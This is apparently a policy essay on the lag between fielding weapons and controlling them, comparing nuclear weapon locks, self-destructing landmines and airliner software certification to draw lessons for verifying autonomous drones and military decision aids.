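A ban on targeting people would avoid the hardest judgement, whether a particular person is a lawful target. It would still allow a drone to attack an air-defence vehicle with people in or beside it, so it would need to come with limits on where and when the drone could fly. The ban would also forbid some attacks that could be lawful, such as one on soldiers crossing an empty field. An army that expected its enemy to break the ban would want a way to detect violations.

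### Checking a software setting

Inspectors can count missiles and measure the radiation from warheads, but they cannot tell how a drone selects targets by looking at it. A technician could change a setting so that the drone chooses a target vehicle itself instead of waiting for its crew to mark one. Fujimoto and Benz, who compare AI with nuclear weapons, write that small laboratories can make advances in AI without the large facilities that nuclear weapons require. The technology may also change while diplomats are negotiating.

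It may be too early for formal arms control. States could instead start with confidence-building measures, which reduce risk through openness and cooperation without setting agreed limits. An army might, for example, tell its rivals what types of target its autonomous drones attack and what the drones do when their radio link fails. Rivals could not take this on trust, but a false statement would embarrass the army if wreckage later contradicted it.

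Logs could provide stronger evidence. A drone could record who marked the target, what its camera showed and which software version it was running. The army could give an outside body a digital fingerprint of each approved version, a short string of characters that would almost certainly change if anyone altered the software. Investigators could then check whether a recovered drone was running an approved version without seeing the secret code.

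A matching fingerprint would not show that the approved software behaved lawfully, and an army could keep a second, undeclared set of drones. The warhead's explosion would also destroy many logs. A drone could transmit its log before the attack, but it would need a working radio link, and the signal could reveal its position. Logs are therefore more useful for investigating a disputed strike after a ceasefire than for checking daily compliance during a war.

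Inspecting a sample of drones can be enough. If 5% of an army's drones had forbidden software, inspectors who examined 59 chosen at random would have a 95% chance of finding at least one. But this works only if the army cannot hide drones or change their settings before the inspectors arrive. Hardware would be harder to change quickly. For example, states could agree that drones that can choose their own targets must carry a specified sealed component, or that other drones must lack the computer needed to run recognition software. The second rule would also prevent drones from using similar software for navigation, so many armies would probably reject it.

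Outsiders can most easily check rules about weapon use that they can observe. Satellite images, wreckage and witnesses can often establish where and when a drone exploded, but they rarely show whether a person approved the attack. States could therefore ban armed drones from flying within five kilometres of a town unless they have a working link to their crew. A drone found there without an antenna or fibre-optic cable would be evidence of a violation, whether it had chosen its own target or flown to fixed coordinates. The ban would cover some weapons that nobody considers autonomous, and an army could fit an antenna that its crew never used.

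Rivals can also make each other's weapons safer without inspections. Ding (2024), in *Keep your enemies safer*, writes that the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated on nuclear safety and security during the Cold War. *The IAEA Solution*, a paper that models technology competition, describes a possible bargain in which the lagging country gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return.

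An army could share a monitor that keeps a drone inside its assigned area, because the monitor wouldn't make the enemy's drones much deadlier. The army would be less willing to share software that distinguishes tractors from air-defence vehicles, because the enemy could use it to find the army's own air-defence vehicles.

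## Earlier weapons whose controls came late

There is a precedent for offering a safety device to an enemy. In 1971 the United States approached the Soviet Union about sharing the design of the coded locks on American nuclear weapons, but the Soviets showed no interest. Some American nuclear weapons in Europe still had no such lock at the time, 17 years after the first ones arrived there.

Landmines also spread long before armies had a reliable way to make them harmless after a battle. By contrast, engineers agreed on how to check airliners' flight-control software before passengers depended on it. These three cases give a rough idea of how late controls can come and what makes them come sooner.

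### Custody on paper

American nuclear weapons arrived in Britain in September 1954 and in West Germany in March 1955. By October 1960 they were also in Italy, France, Turkey, the Netherlands and Greece, according to the US Department of Defense's *History of the Custody and Deployment of Nuclear Weapons* (1978). Crews had to be able to use them within minutes of a Soviet attack, so commanders objected to anything that could slow the crews down.

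Civilian custody was an early control on nuclear weapons. A 1946 law gave that custody to the Atomic Energy Commission. When President Eisenhower approved wider dispersal of the weapons in 1955, the commission kept custody of the most powerful ones and posted its own custodians at the bases. The Joint Chiefs of Staff complained in February 1956 that this arrangement made units less ready to fight. A year later, military officers took over as the commission's custodians, and by 1959 the Pentagon had full custody of all the dispersed weapons. Historians at the US Department of Defense later wrote that the need for quick reaction was "not by any means compatible" with safety requirements.

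Sharing nuclear weapons with allied forces made them harder to control. In December 1957 NATO leaders agreed to keep American warheads ready for allied aircraft and missiles, under American guard. In late 1960 members of Congress toured 15 nuclear sites in eight countries. By one account, they saw a foreign pilot sitting in an armed aircraft on a runway, guarded only by a young American sentry with a carbine. The sentry said he would shoot the pilot for trying to take off without permission, and Harold Agnew, a weapons scientist travelling with the group, told him to shoot the bomb instead.

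At a closed hearing of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (1962), its chairman, Chet Holifield, said the group had found "just a token custody". An April 1962 survey, *Operation of NATO Stockpile Program*, described a similar weakness at the air bases it covered, where American custodians kept account of the weapons but did not control who entered the fenced areas around them.

Accidents added to the worry. In January 1961 a B-52 bomber broke up over North Carolina with two hydrogen bombs aboard, and all but one of the safety mechanisms in one bomb failed. A coded lock is meant to stop a person from setting off a weapon, so engineers needed other devices to keep a crash or fire from doing so. American laboratories developed a modern set of these devices in the early 1970s and began putting it into weapons in 1977, but only about half of the stockpile had it in 1990.

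### Fourteen years to fit the locks

The lock, which became known as a permissive action link, interrupts a circuit that a nuclear weapon needs to arm, and closes it only when someone enters the right code. Scientists proposed a design in January 1961 and showed Congress a prototype that spring. According to the National Security Archive, a research library in Washington, President Kennedy stopped sending nuclear weapons to allied forces until plans for the locks were under way.

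On 6 June 1962, President Kennedy ordered locks for every American nuclear weapon assigned to NATO, including those for American units (White House, *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160*). His science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, had given him five options. The narrowest covered missiles in Turkey and Italy and some allied aircraft, and would cost $2.9 million. Kennedy chose the widest, which would cost about $23 million and take until August 1964.

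Wiesner thought the equipment would protect against a deranged individual and deter soldiers from using a weapon without permission in a crisis, but he acknowledged that it might not stop a group that seized a weapon from using it. Some bombs would get a simple mechanical combination lock until engineers had something better, and there was no lock yet for the Davy Crockett, a very small battlefield weapon.

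General Lyman Lemnitzer, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy that rushing to put coded locks on nuclear weapons could leave American forces "disarmed in effect". If the enemy destroyed the headquarters that held the codes, units would have weapons they could not fire. The objection was reasonable, because congressional inspectors had found a base that relied on ordinary telephone lines to reach its commander in Paris. The committee had promoted the locks but opposed putting them on weapons entirely in American hands, such as those on ships.

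Wiesner had already suggested a compromise that would let commanders keep the codes at whatever level they chose, even with the custodian at the base, who could then release a weapon as quickly as before. The lock would offer less protection in that case, but an army could restrict access to the codes later without changing the weapon.

The National Security Council's *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* (1963) shows how urgent the work seemed that March. Yet in 1974, when Greece and Turkey came close to war over Cyprus, the US defence secretary learned that many of the smaller nuclear weapons still had no lock. The armed forces took about two more years to fit the rest. In 1981 roughly half of the American nuclear weapons in Europe still relied on mechanical locks.

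Fitting a lock does not ensure that people use it properly. Bruce Blair, a former missile officer, claimed that the Air Force had set the launch codes of its Minuteman missiles to eight zeros until 1977. The Air Force has denied this, and Bellovin (2004) points out in *The secret code is 00000000* that Blair confused permissive action links with a different kind of launch control. The story is therefore poor evidence about the weapons in Europe, but anyone inspecting a control should check how crews have set it.

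### Mines that stop working

A landmine stays dangerous after the soldiers who laid it have left. Armies laid millions by hand in the Second World War. In the 1960s American aircraft scattered them over parts of Indochina, and nobody could record exactly where each one fell. By about 1980 the US Army had artillery shells that scattered mines whose timers destroyed them after hours or days.

Most of the world's mines had no timer. In the 1990s the Red Cross estimated that mines were killing or injuring about 2,000 people a month, many of them civilians. Governments responded with the United Nations' *Amended Protocol II* (1996), part of the same convention under which states are now discussing autonomous weapons. For anti-personnel mines that aircraft or artillery scatter, it sets two limits:

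- no more than 10% may fail to destroy themselves within 30 days;
- no more than one in 1,000 may still work as a mine after 120 days.

The second limit requires a backup, usually a battery that runs down and leaves the mine unable to explode. If an army scatters 10,000 mines, up to 1,000 may remain after a month, but no more than ten may still work after four months.

Testers can check these limits fairly easily. To confirm the 120-day limit, they need to lay 2,995 mines and find that none still works after 120 days. Testing the hypothetical drone would take as many flights, but testers can lay all the mines at once and finish in four months. The drone's software would have gone through four more versions in that time.

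Weapons can perform worse in war than in tests. American forces used about 118,000 self-destructing mines in the 1991 Gulf War, and the Pentagon claimed that only one in 10,000 would fail to destroy itself, which would have left about a dozen. The US Government Accountability Office reported in 2002 that a clearance company had found more than 1,000 that had failed to self-destruct in one sector of Kuwait alone. Many may have had dead batteries, and the total may have been within the 10% limit that states later agreed on, but the Pentagon's estimate was far too low.

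The protocol has large exceptions. Soldiers may hand-lay anti-personnel mines that have no timers if they fence, mark and guard the area. The rule for scattered anti-vehicle mines applies only "to the extent feasible", and a United Nations paper shows that in 2006 states still disagreed about how long those mines should stay active. The protocol took effect on 3 December 1998, but a clause allowed states to delay compliance for older anti-personnel mines by up to nine years. Belarus made a declaration under that clause in 2004, according to Verdragenbank, the Dutch government's treaty database.

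In arms control, states commonly report on their own compliance without any inspector checking them. Wan, Tefera and colleagues (2026), in *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, examined 128 agreements and found that nearly 40% had no oversight, not even self-reporting.

Many governments thought the protocol too weak, and in 1997 they negotiated a complete ban on anti-personnel mines. More than 160 states joined, but the United States, Russia and China did not. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland announced they were leaving the ban because of the threat from Russia. All five are still bound by the weaker 1996 rules.

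### Checking flight software before take-off

In 1982 an American committee of engineers and officials published DO-178, a standard for aircraft software. The Airbus A320, the first airliner that pilots flew mainly through digital computers, entered service in 1988. Regulators therefore had an agreed way to examine its software six years before it carried passengers.

Since flight tests alone cannot show that such software is reliable enough, the standard relies on evidence about how engineers wrote and checked the program. They must trace each requirement to the code that carries it out and to a test of that code. For the most critical software, later versions of the standard also require tests showing that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself.

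Suppose the software reverses the engines' thrust only if the aircraft is on the ground and the pilot has asked for it. Three tests are enough:

| On the ground | Pilot has asked | Thrust should reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes |
| No | Yes | No |
| Yes | No | No |

A decision with ten conditions could need as few as 11 tests of this kind, while testing every combination would take 1,024. The method works because a programmer can list the conditions, which nobody can do for a neural network that recognises vehicles.

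This work is expensive because people other than the programmers have to review critical code, and a small change can mean repeating many tests. Airbus also used two types of flight-control computer in the A320, with different processors and separately written software, so that one mistake would be unlikely to disable both. Manufacturers accept long gaps between major updates, and airliners often fly with computers that are old by consumer standards.

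The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can impose these costs because manufacturers need its approval to sell airliners for passenger service in the United States. European regulators have the same power in their market. Airbus and Boeing must meet similar requirements, so neither gains much by skipping the checks. They also have no enemy trying to make their aircraft misidentify the runway.

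Certification does not catch every mistake. When an A320 landed on a wet runway in Warsaw in 1993, its software delayed the reverse thrust and some of the braking because it had not detected enough weight on both main landing legs. The software worked as its designers had specified, but the aircraft ran off the end of the runway and two people died.

The Boeing 737 MAX was a much worse failure. It entered service in May 2017 with software that could push the nose down in response to a single faulty sensor. Two crashes killed 346 people. Investigators found that the FAA had left much of the certification work to Boeing's own employees and did not fully understand the system. Regulators around the world grounded the aircraft in March 2019. The FAA, despite its long experience, did not let it fly again until November 2020, so the control lag for that function was three and a half years from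 entry into service.

### Developing a control and adopting it

| | In the field | Working control | General use | What prompted the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons in Europe | September 1954 | By June 1962 | About 1976 | An inspection by Congress |
| Scattered anti-personnel mines | 1960s | About 1980 | Treaty limits from 1998, with delays until 2007 | Civilian casualties and public campaigns |
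| Flight-control software in airliners | 1988 | 1982 | 1988 | Regulators' requirements |

The lag before a working control existed was nearly eight years for the nuclear weapons, around 15 for the mines and zero for the airliners. These figures depend on the starting date. The lag for the nuclear locks was only four and a half years if counted from NATO's decision in December 1957 to arm allied forces.

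In both military cases, adopting the control took longer than developing it. The American armed forces took about 14 years to fit nuclear weapons with locks that Wiesner considered ready for production in 1962. Self-destructing mines existed for about 18 years before the treaty limits took effect. Faster research would have shortened only part of the delay. Money was not the main obstacle to the locks, which were cheap by the standards of nuclear weapons.

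The three lags average about eight years, or nearly 12 without the airliners, but the average is not a useful forecast. Cases in which nobody ever developed a control have no end date, so any average excludes them and looks too short. Cases in which the control arrived on time attract little attention, and leaving them out makes the average look too long. Comparing the conditions in each case is more informative.

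| | Nuclear locks | Self-destructing mines | Flight software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate of change | New designs every few years | Little change for decades | Long gaps between major versions |
| Testable property | The weapon arms only with the right code | Share still working after a set time | Requirements that engineers can trace and test |
| One owner with authority | The US president | None | A regulator for each market |
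| Visible accidents | Bomber crashes, but no known unauthorised use | Many, mostly far from the governments responsible | Crashes, followed by public inquiries |
| Fit with effectiveness | Disputed at first, later better | Good for armies that expect to advance over the ground | Good, since airlines want safe aircraft |

Mines changed the least of the three but went the longest without controls, because slow change gave engineers time to develop a control without giving armies a reason to use it. In aviation, visible accidents gave airlines a reason to adopt controls, since a crash can drive away passengers. Mine victims had much less influence over the armies that had laid the mines.

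Authority helped most when officials used it before the system entered service. The FAA could keep an aircraft on the ground until it had the evidence. Kennedy had similar leverage while he withheld weapons from allies, but *White House Briefing for Joint Committee on Atomic Energy* (1962) shows that by 1 May, five weeks before he ordered the locks, he had decided to resume deliveries. After that, he depended on the armed forces to install equipment that many commanders did not want.

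Their attitude to the locks improved when they saw a military benefit. Commanders could spread locked weapons out in a crisis, making them harder for the enemy to destroy, with less risk of losing control of them.

### Autonomous weapons

Most of the five conditions favour limits on where and how long an autonomous weapon operates. Testers can measure whether the hypothetical drone stays within these limits. Engineers can keep the software that enforces them unchanged while others retrain the recognition software every four weeks, so evidence about the limits can accumulate across updates. The limits also protect the army's own soldiers. Pilots already accept automatic ground-collision avoidance, which shows that a well-designed limit need not make a weapon less useful.

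Treaty negotiators could borrow the form of the mine rules and require that no more than one drone in 1,000 still has a live warhead an hour after its approved period ends. If the drone's fuze cannot work without power, a dead battery would serve as a backup, as it does in a mine. States would still have to agree on the test conditions, and the finds in Kuwait are a good reason to check after a war whether the drones met the limit.

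Choosing a target has much less in common with the cases where controls succeeded. The software changes in weeks, the enemy tries to deceive it, and there is no agreed way to measure whether it chose correctly. A defence minister can hold back a weapon until testers are satisfied, as an aviation regulator would, but cannot hold back an enemy's weapons. Some accidents are also less visible than others. The deaths of allied aircrew in the Patriot shootdowns led to inquiries, but a civilian death behind enemy lines might not.

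Russia's V2U, which probably selects its own targets, entered combat in February 2025. If a working control on target selection took as long as the nuclear locks did, it would arrive in November 2032. By then, software updated every four weeks would have gone through about 100 versions. A control for the 2025 version would be of little use unless it also worked on later ones, so researchers would do better to look for methods that can check each new version quickly.

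### Decision aids

Decision aids change as quickly as autonomous weapons, and the supplier sometimes decides when. A few of their properties are easy to test, such as whether the software withholds a suspected artillery position when the last sighting is too old. It is much harder to test whether its ranking is sensible. A defence ministry can set conditions for buying an aid, but it may not own the model inside, and a treaty on autonomous weapons might not cover decision aids at all.

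Their accidents are also harder to recognise. If the hypothetical brigade shells a tractor, its records will show that an officer approved the target. Investigators may blame the officer and never ask why the software ranked the tractor so highly. Flight recorders make this omission less likely in airliner investigations, and a headquarters could keep similar records of what the aid displayed and what the officer opened.

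Some checks would make the brigade more effective by helping it avoid shelling a tractor instead of an enemy gun. Others would slow it down, and commanders would resist them, as Lemnitzer resisted the hurried installation of locks on nuclear weapons. Withdrawing a faulty aid would be harder than grounding the 737 MAX, because airlines had other aircraft to fly. A brigade whose staff can no longer work without the aid may keep using it even after learning of a serious fault.

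An officer's approval of a target can become a formality, much like the American custody of nuclear bombs that Holifield's group found in 1960, when the sentry controlled the bomb only in name. The group discovered this without waiting for a disaster because its members had a legal right to visit the bases, had access to secret information and brought a weapons scientist. A similar group could visit headquarters that use decision aids, watch officers approve targets and ask what they would do if they thought the software was wrong.
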